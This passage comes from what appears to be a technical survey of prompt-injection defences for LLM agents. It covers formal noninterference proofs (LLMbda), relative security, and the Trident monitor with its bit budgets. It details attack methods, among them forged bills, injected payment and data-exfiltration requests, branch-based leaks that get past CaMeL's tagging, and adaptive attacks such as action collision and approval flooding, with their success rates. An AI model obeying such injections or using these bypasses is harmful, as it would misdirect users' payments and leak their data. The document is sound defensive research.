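The second position is that learned models have to make some of these security decisions. A program can enforce a rule such as "never write outside this folder", but it can't easily tell whether a new billing address is a sensible replacement for the one that failed. Xiang and colleagues would let a model make that one narrow decision without seeing raw outside text. They accept that this rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim to make successful attacks difficult. They compare the agent to a human assistant, who might fall for a good phishing email but wouldn't obey a stranger's post on social media.

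Their third position is that people should be involved where the request itself is ambiguous. For example, a public bug report may tell a coding agent to download and run a script to reproduce the bug. That instruction is relevant to the task but may also be an attack, and whether to accept the risk depends on the user or the organisation.

The paper proposes three mechanisms:

1. The agent keeps its task as a structured record, such as a tree of steps with the source of each instruction. When it wants to change the plan, it submits a typed difference, for example "add step: install library X". The judge sees only the record and the proposed difference.
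2. Before acting, the model repeats the instructions it intends to follow. Software matches their wording against the trusted and untrusted parts of the input to find where each came from. The system can then block instructions from outside, ask the user, or send them to the judge. It can also have the model predict, before opening a source, whether that source should contain instructions at all.
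3. A model writes a small checking program for each step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the revenue column of the right table and ignore all the surrounding prose.

### Whether a structured record can be trusted

If the judge reads a structured record instead of the web page, an attacker can't use the page's text to persuade it that a change is urgent or already approved. But the record is still computed from untrusted text, so it is also untrusted under the rules for integrity labels. FIDES could justify endorsing a yes-or-no answer because the attacker had only two options, but a plan difference containing a package name or a web address leaves the attacker many more.

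In the billing example, an attacker who has edited the documentation could get the agent to propose a different address that looks just as plausible. The judge would see a record of what looks like a reasonable change. For the caterer's email, the record might contain "pay invoice, account number from caterer's email", which would be accurate whether the account was the caterer's or the attacker's. The record might also be too short to show that the email mentioned a change of bank details, which would have made a person suspicious.

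Tracing instructions can miss attacks in a different way. Ma and colleagues' system produced a false bill for an agent protected by a filter. The bill listed a payee account, an amount of 0.01 and a due date, followed by a notice that the payment destination had changed. It contained no explicit instruction to the agent, but the agent paid. Because the user had asked it to pay the bill, a model asked to repeat its instructions could truthfully repeat only that request. Word matching could also fail if the model paraphrases an injected instruction or leaves it out. Xiang and colleagues reply that an order to conceal instructions is itself an instruction that the system can trace, but this works only if the model repeats it.

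The checking program would stop an injected paragraph from changing the revenue figure, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who can edit the table. The program also has to fit the page's layout. If the model reads the page to learn the layout, the attacker can influence the program. If the model guesses the layout instead, the program may reject pages that haven't been tampered with.

The proposals would work better with ordinary rules about sources. For instance, software could require the new billing address to be on the same server as the old one, regardless of the judge's output. Xiang and colleagues prefer rules wherever they are sufficient. Ma and colleagues found the strongest protection in CaMeL and ROPE, which both restrict where a tool's arguments may come from.

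Xiang and colleagues report no experiments on their three mechanisms. The closest thing to a test is DRIFT's judge, which answers a narrow question about a structured list, and its results give some support to the idea of constraining the judge. But the list omits the arguments, and including more detail would give the judge more information while also giving the attacker more to falsify. *Trident* instead uses a policy model that reads no results.

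### Evidence, persuasion and delegated authority

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define what a secure decision based on untrusted data would be. They split security into four properties, and call an agent that has all of them one with intent-to-execution integrity:

- Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from the user.
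- Data flow integrity means that values reach only the places they are allowed to go.
- Tool integrity means that tools do only what they advertise.
- Judgment integrity means that irrelevant material in the data doesn't sway the agent's decisions.

To make the last one precise, let $J(q, d)$ be the agent's decision for a request $q$ and untrusted data $d$. Let $\delta$ be an addition to the data that would not change the correct answer. Judgment integrity requires that, for every such $\delta$,

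$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d),$$

where $d \oplus \delta$ is the data with the addition. If an agent is reviewing a scientific paper, for example, a sentence claiming that leading experts admire the paper should not change the score.

Qu and colleagues rate Progent and DRIFT as giving partial instruction integrity and no judgment integrity. They think judgment integrity is the hardest of the four to protect, apart from the special problems of untrusted tools, because the agent can't ignore the data it is judging. An agent reviewing a paper has to use the paper as evidence, and a model deciding whether a result justifies a new plan has to use the result. DRIFT's filter can be seen as an attempt to remove $\delta$ before the agent reads the data, but nothing guarantees that it finds every $\delta$ or leaves the evidence intact.

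The formula is useful for testing, since a researcher can add flattery to a paper and see whether the score moves. A running agent can't make this check, because it has only one version of the data and doesn't know the correct answer. The formula also covers persuasion better than lies. A forged email with new bank details is highly relevant to a payment, and if the agent has no other source, even a perfect reader may not be able to tell that the details are false.

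Instruction integrity has an exception for authority that the user deliberately delegates. If the user says "follow this recipe", the recipe's steps count as authorised "within the delegated scope". In the to-do example, the user delegated authority to one email, so its request for a Slack summary is legitimate, but the injected line in another email has no authority. Tracing each instruction to its source, as Xiang and colleagues propose, would be enough to distinguish the two.

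It would not be enough for the caterer's email, where the user has asked the agent to handle the requests and an attacker has added one. If the delegation covers everything in the email, sending the attendee list is authorised, and the agent satisfies instruction integrity while leaking personal data. If it covers only what the user would have wanted, a person or model has to work out what that is. Qu and colleagues don't say how to set the delegation's scope.

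## What has been proved about isolation: the LLMbda calculus and machine-checked definitions

A proof can cover every attack, including ones nobody has written yet, whereas tests show only that particular attacks failed against a particular agent. But a proof holds only for an exactly stated property and under stated assumptions. Two lines of work from 2026 offer such proofs for isolated agents, both using a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

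### Comparing two runs

Suppose an agent runs twice with the same user request and all other trusted data unchanged, but the caterer's email is different. Noninterference requires a chosen part of the agent's behaviour to be the same in both runs, usually every value that carries the trusted label. The chosen part can't be everything the agent does, because summaries of different emails should differ.

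To write this down, let $m$ be a label, and write $x \sim_m y$ if $x$ and $y$ agree on everything labelled $m$ or lower. Ignoring chance for now, a program $P$ is noninterfering if, for every $m$,

$$x \sim_m y \;\Rightarrow\; P(x) \sim_m P(y).$$

With $m = \mathbf{T}$, this means untrusted inputs can change only outputs labelled $\mathbf{U}$. The confidentiality version replaces "trusted" with "public" and "untrusted" with "secret", so changing a secret input does not change any public output.

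The ordinary agent loop satisfies noninterference trivially, even if it wires money to a stranger, because it labels everything after the first email untrusted. The property becomes useful when combined with a policy. If the payment tool rejects every recipient labelled $\mathbf{U}$, noninterference guarantees that the email did not influence who receives any payment that goes through.

### Chance and unfinished runs

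A language model samples its replies, so an agent may behave differently in two runs on identical data. The definition therefore has to compare the probabilities of each outcome. Programs can also fail to finish, for instance because a policy check stops them. Like most guarantees of this kind, the one for language models is termination-insensitive, which means it allows hidden data to affect whether a program finishes but nothing else.

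To combine the two, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, first tried comparing only the runs that finish. This turned out to be wrong because the comparison fails for a made-up program that asks the model to flip a fair coin and reports the result, but runs forever if the coin lands heads and a secret is true.

| Secret | Reports heads | Reports tails | Never finishes |
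|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Among the runs that finish, heads comes up half the time in the first case and never in the second. The comparison would reject this program, although the secret affected only whether it finished.

Garby and colleagues instead require the two sets of probabilities, $\mu$ and $\nu$, to be compatible:

$$\exists\, \omega:\quad \mu \le \omega, \quad \nu \le \omega, \quad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

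One could make $\mu$ and $\nu$ equal just by letting more runs finish. In the example, $\omega$ gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each. The definition also limits the leak. The statistical distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the example, the distance and the average are both 1/4. An agent that always finishes must therefore produce the same probabilities whatever the hidden data, but the guarantee is weaker for an agent that policy checks often stop.

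### A language for agents

The LLMbda calculus is a very small programming language designed for proving things about agents. Besides ordinary functions and data, it has these constructs:

- `@e` sends the prompt `e` to the model and runs the reply as code.
- `fork e` runs `e` on a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.
- A label can go on any value, and `assert` stops the program if a value's label is higher than a policy allows.
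- `endorse` lowers a value's integrity label.

A conversation's label is at least as high as the label of every message sent to it, and code from a reply runs at the conversation's label. If the model writes code after reading an untrusted email, everything the code computes is untrusted, even a constant the model made up.

The main theorem states that every program that never runs `endorse` satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference at every label. These programs include agents that write and run their own code. For programs that do run `endorse`, the guarantee covers only confidentiality. The theorem holds whatever a hostile reply contains, but it assumes that the inputs have the right labels and that each reply depends only on the conversation so far and on chance.

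The proof compares the real program with an imaginary one that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes too high to see and returns a dummy value instead. The imaginary program never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities in both runs. It also finishes at least as often as the real one, so its probabilities can serve as $\omega$.

FIDES has a formal guarantee for one agent loop, but CaMeL, which runs whatever program its planner writes, has no comparable theorem. The LLMbda interpreter, which calls the real model, is written in the proof assistant Lean, and Garby and colleagues proved that its behaviour matches the language's definition.

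### The dual LLM pattern as a program

In LLMbda, a quarantined model is a short function. In simplified form:

```
quarantine(prompt) = fork (clear; @prompt)
```

The function copies the conversation, empties the copy, asks the question there and discards the copy. It returns the answer with an untrusted label, but the email never enters the planner's conversation.

If a programmer forgot the `fork`, the email would enter the main conversation and taint everything after it. The theorem would still hold, because the labels provide the security, but the agent would fail its policy checks. Isolation helps avoid those failures and keep the agent useful.

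In one example, the user wants to send Bob a meeting reminder, and an injected line in Bob's email asks for a cancellation instead. The planner writes a program that includes the subject and body of the reminder, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects and bodies, so the attacker can't turn the reminder into a cancellation. The tool accepts the address even though it is untrusted, so the theorem doesn't guarantee who receives the reminder.

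### Relaxing the rules on purpose

Some tasks require treating untrusted data as trusted. For example, an agent might sort an email into one of several categories and put the category in the subject of its reply. In LLMbda, the program must mark this with `endorse`, which an auditor can find. FIDES also accepts small answers drawn from untrusted data, but Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a run whether an accepted value was a harmless exception or a real leak.

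`endorse` provably cannot leak secrets, however often a program uses it, because it changes only the integrity part of a label. It has no effect inside code that the model wrote after reading untrusted text, because everything that code produces stays untrusted. But if a program endorses an attacker's text before the model writes code based on it, that code counts as trusted and can endorse anything.

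A stricter version of `endorse` prevents this by adding a permanent mark to everything it endorses and refusing any value that already has the mark. Another version endorses only values from a fixed list of $n$ items, which lets the attacker pass at most $\log_2 n$ bits. It has to endorse the value before checking the list, because otherwise the program would branch on untrusted data, and an endorsement inside that branch would have no effect. Garby and colleagues have not formally proved what either version achieves.

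They also built Randori, an agent in LLMbda, and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table shows results with MiMo-v2.5, one of the three models they used.

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

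Randori's planner decides what to endorse when it writes the plan, before it has seen any untrusted data. Part of Randori's advantage comes from policies that are deliberately looser than CaMeL's. The margins of error are also wide, because there are only 16 tasks.

Across all three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file that the attacker had replaced. The planner had endorsed the file's contents, so the attack broke no rule. In a more surprising attack on CaMeL without policy checks, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions, and the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. The plan never changed, but whoever wrote the file could choose any action.

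### How a branch reveals a hidden value

Consider this program:

```
reply = "no"
if balance > 10000: reply = "yes"
send_email(to=outsider, body=reply)
```

The outsider learns whether the balance is above 10,000, although no part of the balance is in the email. Both possible replies are constants that the planner wrote. This is an implicit flow, in which a hidden value affects the output only by deciding which branch runs. Explicit secrecy, the property behind FIDES's label tracking, doesn't cover implicit flows.

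In CaMeL's normal mode, tags follow data only, so `reply` stays public and the email goes out. In strict mode, values also inherit the tags of the conditions that control them. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), strict mode addresses the CaMeL paper's examples of leaks through branches and through errors that change later actions. In the program above, "yes" would inherit the balance's tag, and a policy could block the email.

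But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a variable only in the branch it actually runs. If the balance is low, the second line changes nothing, so `reply` stays public and "no" goes out. A slightly longer program, based on an example from the 1970s, leaks the answer without ever triggering the policy:

```
low = true
rich = true
if balance > 10000: low = false
if low: rich = false
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, body="rich")
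```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `low` to false and tags it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `low` stays true and public, and the fourth line sets `rich` to false without adding a tag. In both cases `rich` ends up public and equal to the secret.

LLMbda prevents this for its conversations by stopping a program that tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Stopping the program can still reveal one bit, which is the leak that termination-insensitive noninterference allows.

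A one-bit leak matters more if the program can restart. Even if CaMeL censors the whole error message, its untracked retry loop still receives one bit, which is whether the policy blocked the attempt. If an attacker can make each attempt test a different bit of a secret, 20 attempts reveal a 20-bit secret. Randori avoids this by writing and correcting its plan on made-up data, where failures reveal nothing about the real account.

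Another approach is to check the code before it runs, when a checker can examine both branches. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses the type checker of the programming language Scala. The checker rejects code that handles classified data if that code could print, write files or use the network. TACIT's planner can use far more of its language than CaMeL's can, but Garby and colleagues point out that nobody has machine-checked a theorem about the whole system.

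### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference also rejects some agents that do exactly what their users want. Suppose Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker can request one, so what the attacker sees depends on Alice's private calendar. A policy could make an exception for the calendar, but someone would have to write such a policy for every task.

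*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, uses a reference agent instead. The reference runs the same fixed plan under the same policy checks, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker writes the same thing but sees different results because the secrets differ. An agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference also has a leak between the same two secrets, even if the attacker has to write something different to get it.

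The assistant is still relatively secure if an injection makes it send Alice's calendar, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the calendar too. It is no longer relatively secure if the injection also makes it send a password reset code, because no email makes the reference reveal that code.

The paper gives verdicts on 25 small agents, proved in the proof assistant Isabelle. Three follow the dual LLM pattern:

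| Agent | What its plan does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged | Gives the quarantined model Alice's private notes and the attacker's email, and sends the attacker the reply it writes | Leaks, because the injected model can quote the notes |
| Tagged | Does the same, but with CaMeL-style tags and a check that blocks private values | Secure whatever the quarantined model does |
| Tagged, with a branch | Asks the quarantined model a question, then sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer | Leaks, because the injected model can base its answer on the notes |

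The tagged agent's security makes it much less useful. The tags mark every reply as private because the model read the notes, so the check blocks legitimate replies too. An agent that does nothing would also pass the security test, so task completion needs a separate test. If the attacker can see the contents of blocked messages, even the tagged agent leaks.

In the third agent, both constants are public and every message passes the check, just as in the three-line program above. Tags that follow only data therefore aren't enough once a plan branches on an answer from the quarantined model. The paper uses these tags to represent CaMeL's normal mode but doesn't model strict mode, so it doesn't show whether strict mode would be enough.

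Relative security can be too permissive. Suppose the reference lets an attacker guess a secret and learn whether the guess is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret still counts as secure, because for any two secrets, some guess would have distinguished them. The paper defines a stricter version that fixes the reference's input before anyone knows the secrets, and under this version the injection counts as insecure.

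*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) applies the same comparison to what an attacker can cause. An agent has relative integrity if the reference could have taken the same actions for some untrusted input. When the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the agent fails this test if an injection can make it send a second payment. It can pass even if an injection can change the payee to Mallory, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice named Mallory. A proof of relative integrity therefore does not protect against the caterer's changed bank details.

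### Labels, answers and repeated relaxation

All of these proofs start from labels that someone assigned. If a developer marks a calendar as trusted but outsiders can add invitations to it, an attacker can write data that is labeled trusted, and the theorems still hold. *PerMIT* (2026), which has its own Lean proof about agents' long-term memory, notes that the proof assistant checks the mathematical statements, not whether a deployed agent matches them. The models also leave out some channels, such as the one studied in *PolicySniff*, where an observer infers an agent's policy by timing the observer's own work on a shared graphics chip.

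The proofs also don't require the quarantined model to answer correctly. They assume an attacker may cause a false answer, and they limit only where that answer can go. An agent asked what a contract says can therefore satisfy noninterference and still give the wrong answer.

Loops create another problem. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that any fixed plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. The theorem applies when each injected instruction makes a single call. But an agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back. In one of the paper's examples, the agent regains permission to send messages each time a new private report arrives. In the second round, the malicious email from the first round is still in the model's conversation, and the agent sends the new report to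 the attacker.

Starting each round with an empty conversation fixes this example if nothing else carries over. The paper also models a real attack on ChatGPT that stored an instruction in long-term memory, and the instruction then entered every later conversation.

This theorem doesn't cover an agent that replans after each result, because such an agent has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. LLMbda can express such an agent, but the agent must endorse something to act on what it reads. The stricter `endorse` would stop a planner that asks a second question because of the first answer, since the second answer would inherit the first answer's mark. The list-based version lets the planner continue, but the attacker's choices multiply with every round, as they do with FIDES's typed answers. Unlike *Trident*'s theorems, LLMbda's set no limit on the total.

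## Metering what untrusted data can tell the planner: Trident

Trident, which came out in November 2026, limits the total number of bits the planner can learn from untrusted data during a task. As in FIDES, the planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, but every answer an attacker could have influenced counts toward the limit. Once the planner reaches the limit, it gets no more of these answers.

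### Three models and a monitor

Trident divides the agent's work among three language models:

- The planner sees the user's request, the tool descriptions, its own earlier proposals, the replies to them and the remaining allowance. It never receives raw untrusted text.
- A quarantined model, which *Trident* calls the Data-LLM, reads the untrusted text and answers the planner's questions about it. It has no permissions.
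- A policy model writes the rules for the task from the request, the tool descriptions and the administrator's standing rules. Unlike Progent's policy model, it never sees what the agent reads.

None of the three can act directly. A reference monitor sits between them. It is ordinary software that checks each proposed tool call against the rules, runs the calls that pass and stores untrusted results behind handles. After each call, the planner receives `OK` if the call ran or `FAIL` if it did not, and may also receive handles and trusted values.

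If the planner proposes a call that no rule covers, the monitor either refuses the call or asks the user. It never asks the policy model for a new rule for that reason alone, because the policy model's trusted inputs haven't changed since the start, and writing rules at the planner's request would give the planner control of the policy.

### Writing the rules before opening the email

In the caterer case, the user says whose email to follow and which account to pay from, but doesn't name the caterer or the amount. The policy model has to allow for a payment without knowing who will receive it. Trident does this with four kinds of rule:

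- The root policy comes from the administrator and applies to every task. Not even the user can override it during a task.
- The task ceiling limits what this task may involve. Here it allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file, and emails to Jane and the vendor's contact.
- The initial policy covers what the agent can do straight away, which is to read Jane's email and then write to her.
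- Templates are rules with a blank. `pay_vendor(θ)` allows one payment of up to $5,000 to the account θ, which must come from the company's vendor records. A second template allows email to the vendor's contact.

The company has three vendors on file (Panera, Starbucks and Dunkin Donuts), so there are only three ways to fill the blank. When the agent looks up a vendor, the monitor copies the details from that vendor's record into the templates and activates them, without consulting any model. The agent's permissions therefore depend on what it learns, but only in ways the policy model set out in advance.

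Each policy is a finite-state machine, so it can restrict the order and number of calls. Before the task starts, a solver compares the policies in two ways. $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, ignoring order, and $L(P)$ is the set of call sequences it allows. Writing to Jane is in $A(P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the initial policy, but a sequence that writes to her before reading her email is not in $L(P_0)$. The monitor requires

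$$A(P_0) \subseteq A(P_{\text{ceil}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{root}}), \qquad L(P_0) \subseteq L(P_{\text{ceil}}) \subseteq L(P_{\text{root}}).$$

Every possible version of every template must also fit within the ceiling. If a check fails, the policy model receives a counterexample and can try again a limited number of times.

### Paying the caterer

With no attack, the task goes like this:

1. The planner asks to read the email Jane forwarded, and the monitor returns a handle.
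2. The planner sends the quarantined model a form with four items: whether the email contains an invoice, which vendor on file sent it, the amount, and a draft reply. The planner sees the first two answers, "yes" and "Panera". The amount and the draft stay behind handles.
3. The planner looks up Panera in the vendor records, which activates both templates.
4. The planner proposes a payment to the account on Panera's record, with the hidden amount as an argument. The amount is untrusted, but the template accepts any amount up to $5,000. The payment uses up the template.
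5. The planner sends the draft reply to Panera's contact and tells Jane that the work is done.

Suppose the email also contains the two injected lines, and the quarantined model follows both. It can extract the attacker's account number, and the planner may propose paying it. But the planner has only an untrusted handle for that number, and the payment template requires a trusted account from a vendor record. The request for the attendee list fails because the outside address belongs to neither Jane nor Panera's contact. Both calls also fail the root policy, so the monitor refuses them without asking the user, and the planner receives only `FAIL`.

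Unlike CaMeL with its payment policy, Trident can pay the real caterer, because the company already has the caterer's details. Under the same root policy, a new caterer would go unpaid until someone added it to the vendor records.

The user decides whether to allow a call that passes the root policy but goes beyond the task's own rules. For instance, if Panera also charges a small damage fee, a second payment would exceed the ceiling. The user can approve that exact payment once or ask for a rule allowing more payments to Panera. The policy model drafts the rule from the user's words, the solver checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms the final version.

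### What each answer costs

Trident distinguishes between control fields, which have a fixed, finite set of possible values, and payload fields, such as free text, email addresses and web addresses. The planner sees control fields and pays for them. Payload fields stay behind handles and cost nothing. The planner can make these queries:

| Query | What comes back | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Yes or no | $1$ |
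| Classify into $k$ categories | One category | $\log_2 k$ |
| Select from $n$ candidates | One candidate's position, or none | $\log_2(n+1)$ |
| Count up to $N$ | A whole number from 0 to $N$ | $\log_2(N+1)$ |
| Extract | Handles for the extracted values | $0$ |
| Compose | A handle for the new text | $0$ |
| Form | Any mixture of control fields and handles | The sum for its control fields |

These charges come out of an influence budget, $\beta$. Each `OK` or `FAIL` reply uses one bit of a separate feedback budget, $\sigma$. The monitor doesn't charge for a reply that nothing hidden could affect. For example, it doesn't charge for the first read of Jane's email, because permission to read the email doesn't depend on its contents. The monitor does charge for less obvious information, such as the length of a list. The charge never depends on the actual answer, because the planner can see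 the remaining budget and could otherwise learn something from it.

For the caterer's form, the yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit, the choice among three vendors costs $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, and the status reply costs 1. The total is about 3.58 bits, and

$$2^{1 + \log_2 3 + 1} = 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12.$$

So if the agent sends only this form, whoever controls the email can choose among at most 12 courses of action. The true number is 7, six combinations of answers plus the failure, because a failed form returns no answers.

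Costa and colleagues had already described a yes-or-no answer as one bit of influence, but FIDES doesn't add up the bits across answers. The idea of measuring integrity in bits goes back at least to 2010, when Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defined contamination as the amount of information about untrusted inputs that someone can learn from trusted inputs and outputs. They suggested that a monitor could limit contamination while a program runs.

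They also showed why adding up separate charges can overestimate the total. Suppose an attacker picks a hidden number, and a user looks first at its last binary digit and then at its last two. The charges add up to 3 bits, but the user has learned only 2. Trident's running total can overestimate in the same way, which is safe but uses up the budget faster than necessary.

The budgets already account for what the planner has learned, so the planner's decisions don't become tainted and Trident avoids label creep. The drawback is that a "trusted" value may still have been influenced by answers already charged to the budgets. For example, the account on Panera's record counts as trusted even though an untrusted email led the planner to that record.

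### The two theorems

The first theorem, authority confinement, concerns what the agent is able to do. Let $\text{Enabled}(P_t)$ be the calls that the task's rules allow at step $t$, and let $\mathcal{E}_t$ be all the calls that the rules written so far could ever allow, including templates that are still blank. At every step,

$$\text{Enabled}(P_t) \subseteq \mathcal{E}_t \subseteq A(P_{\text{root}}).$$

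Only a rule the user has confirmed can enlarge $\mathcal{E}_t$ during the task. Every call that runs must pass the root policy, including calls the user approves.

The second theorem, bounded influence, concerns how far an attacker can steer the agent. It counts observable traces. A trace records the planner's proposals, the replies, the calls that ran and how the run ended, but not the contents of handles. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's review decisions stay the same, all possible attacks together can produce at most

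$$\lfloor 2^{\beta + \sigma} \rfloor$$

observable traces. As a corollary, if both budgets are zero, every attack produces the same trace. This is noninterference for the plan, though the contents of the handles can still differ.

Both theorems depend on several assumptions:

- Every tool call goes through the monitor, and the planner can't learn anything from side channels such as timing.
- Each tool's description correctly lists the data it reads, selects and changes, and the monitor tracks how results depend on that data.
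- The root policy doesn't change, the solver's proofs are correct, and nobody has tampered with the screen where the user reviews requests.
- Calls run one at a time, and every call the monitor allows succeeds.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because real tools fail, sometimes for reasons an outsider controls. Holding the user's decisions fixed also matters, because the count leaves out what an attacker could gain by persuading the user to approve something.

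### Why the count holds

If two runs differ only in the caterer's email, the planner starts with the same information in both. Its random choices are also the same, so it makes the same first proposal. For the planner, the runs stay identical until a charged reply differs. The sequence of charged replies therefore determines the whole trace, so counting the possible sequences is enough.

These sequences form a tree that branches at each charged reply. Suppose $r$ bits remain, and the next reply has $d$ possible values and costs $c$ bits. The charging rule ensures that $d \le 2^c$. Each branch then has $r - c$ bits left. If each can lead to at most $2^{r-c}$ traces, the total is at most

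$$d \cdot 2^{r-c} \;\le\; 2^c \cdot 2^{r-c} \;=\; 2^r.$$

The proof of the bound starts at the leaves of the tree and works back to the root. It treats each branch separately, so the bound holds even if the planner's questions differ between branches.

*Trident* draws the tree for a shortened caterer task, in which the planner sends the form and then proposes the payment, with $\beta = 3$ and $\sigma = 2$. The bound is $2^5 = 32$, but the tree has only 10 endings. This is the expected number if the form can fail (1 ending), find no invoice (3, one for each vendor), or find an invoice and lead to a payment that runs or doesn't ($3 \times 2 = 6$).

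The researchers formalised the monitor's rules in Lean and machine-checked the proofs of both guarantees. They also used Nagini, a verification tool for Python, to check selected parts of the monitor's implementation, including its budget accounting, label tracking and policy enforcement. They have not yet verified the full implementation. No proof can establish that an administrator has described a tool correctly or written a root policy without gaps.

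### From twelve traces to billions

Real tasks use far more than 3.58 bits. On ReplanInject, the paper's own benchmark, the monitor counted 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback in the median run, depending on the model. Adding the two ranges gives 24 to 36 bits, or about 17 million to 69 billion possible traces. Nobody could review them all, although most may be harmless or never occur, and every call in them must pass the root policy.

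In one recorded run, the user asked the agent to compare two suppliers' offers, choose the cheapest that could arrive by a deadline, and pay the supplier's usual account. An attacker had added a different account to one offer, but the agent paid the right one. The planner used 1 bit per offer to learn whether each could meet the deadline and 2.8 bits to find the supplier among six past transactions. It used the most, 6 bits, to learn the number of records in the payment tool's reply, which had nothing to do with choosing a supplier. With 4 bits of feedback, the run used 14.8 bits in total, enough for nearly 30,000 traces.

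*GIF* (2026) instead measures how much information about a particular part of the input appears in a model's output. This measurement could be much lower than the amount Trident counts when an answer barely depends on the attacker's text. But Trident's cap holds regardless of how the models behave.

In the main experiments, the researchers set the budgets too high to stop anything. The security results therefore come from hiding text, enforcing policies and asking the user, and don't measure the benefit of metering. To estimate that benefit, the researchers replayed the recorded ReplanInject runs with each budget capped at 32 bits. They counted any run that went over a cap as a failed task, and counted an attack as stopped only if the run went over before the attacker's call.

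With GPT-4.1, the caps reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. When every approval request was granted, they also cut attack success from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other three models, attack success fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, but task completion dropped by 8 to 15 percentage points. Two 32-bit budgets still allow $2^{64}$ traces, or about 18 quintillion, so the reduction in attack success must come from cutting off long runs, not from leaving the attacker few options. The replay is an estimate, since a planner shown a smaller budget might issue fewer questions.

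The researchers suggest setting the budgets from runs without attacks. Caps that covered 95% of the successful runs ranged from 39 to 88 bits of influence and from 10 to 23 bits of feedback. In the replay, these caps lowered task completion by 1 to 5 points and attack success by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Budgets that let the agent work normally therefore added little protection in these tests.

Hiding the text seems to have worked well. The researchers searched everything the planners received for pieces of the injections, which were typically about 430 characters long on ReplanInject. No planner received a piece longer than 46 characters, and every piece of at least 24 characters that reached a planner also appeared in an attack-free run of the same task or in the planner's own proposals.

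Trident can also cover several agents with one monitor and one pair of budgets, so the bound applies to all their planners together. In a small test with a coordinator and several specialist agents, injected text appeared to reach the coordinator in 1 of 90 attacked runs with Trident and 17 of 90 without it. The one match with Trident was only a set of booking dates the user had supplied.

### When the user has to decide

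Trident requested approval between 0.91 and 1.25 times per attacked run on ReplanInject, and about half as often on AgentDojo. Most requests were for actions the task needed. On ReplanInject, only 5.7% to 8.8% of requests showed the attacker's call, meaning they named its target, such as the attacker's account. In 93.3% of attacked runs, the planner never proposed that call.

When the researchers granted every request, between 3.4% and 4.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's call. On AgentDojo, one attack in 909 succeeded with the open model gpt-oss-120b even when the user refused these requests. It made the agent visit a web page, which the root policy allowed for any task without approval.

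A real user would fall somewhere in between. The researchers calculate that if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests showing the attacker's call, at most 0.6% of ReplanInject attacks would succeed. That error rate seems optimistic, because testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure cited in *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). A high approval rate isn't alarming in itself, since a perfect reviewer of Trident's requests would also approve more than nine in ten, but users may refuse harmless requests and approve those showing the attacker's call.

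Trident also approves some calls on the user's behalf. If a call passes the root policy but not the task's rules, and all its arguments are trusted, the monitor allows that exact call once without showing it to anyone. This reduces interruptions, but a false answer could have influenced which trusted values the planner chose.

To see how much the handwritten root policies mattered, the researchers replaced them with generic ones that allowed every read and required a task rule or an approval for every write. GPT-4.1 then completed 52.5% of attacked tasks, down from 54.2%. Approval requests rose only from 0.91 to 1.07 per run, and attack success when every request was granted rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. On this benchmark, a detailed root policy mainly helped by automatically refusing requests that a user might wrongly approve.

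### Attacks designed for Trident

The researchers also tested attacks adapted to the defence, using GPT-4.1 and granting every request. One was AgentVigil, an automated search that starts from 13 injection templates, two of them written for Trident. Over ten rounds, a helper model rewrote promising templates while the search tracked which ones worked. Its best result was a success rate of 80.0% against an undefended agent and 6.3% against Trident, about the same as the strongest of the benchmark's standard injections (6.7%).

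They wrote three other attacks by hand:

- Action amplification lists the attacker's action among several required follow-ups, so that the quarantined model reports it as part of the task.
- Action collision presents the attacker's value as a correction to something the user asked for, such as a new account for an expected payment.
- Approval flooding splits the attacker's action into eight parts, each supposedly authorised, to bury the user in requests.

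Flooding failed to increase the number of requests, which stayed at 0.92 per run, and no run produced more than six. Action collision was the strongest attack, succeeding in 10.0% of runs. Every successful attack involved a request that showed the attacker's call, so a perfectly attentive user would have stopped them all.

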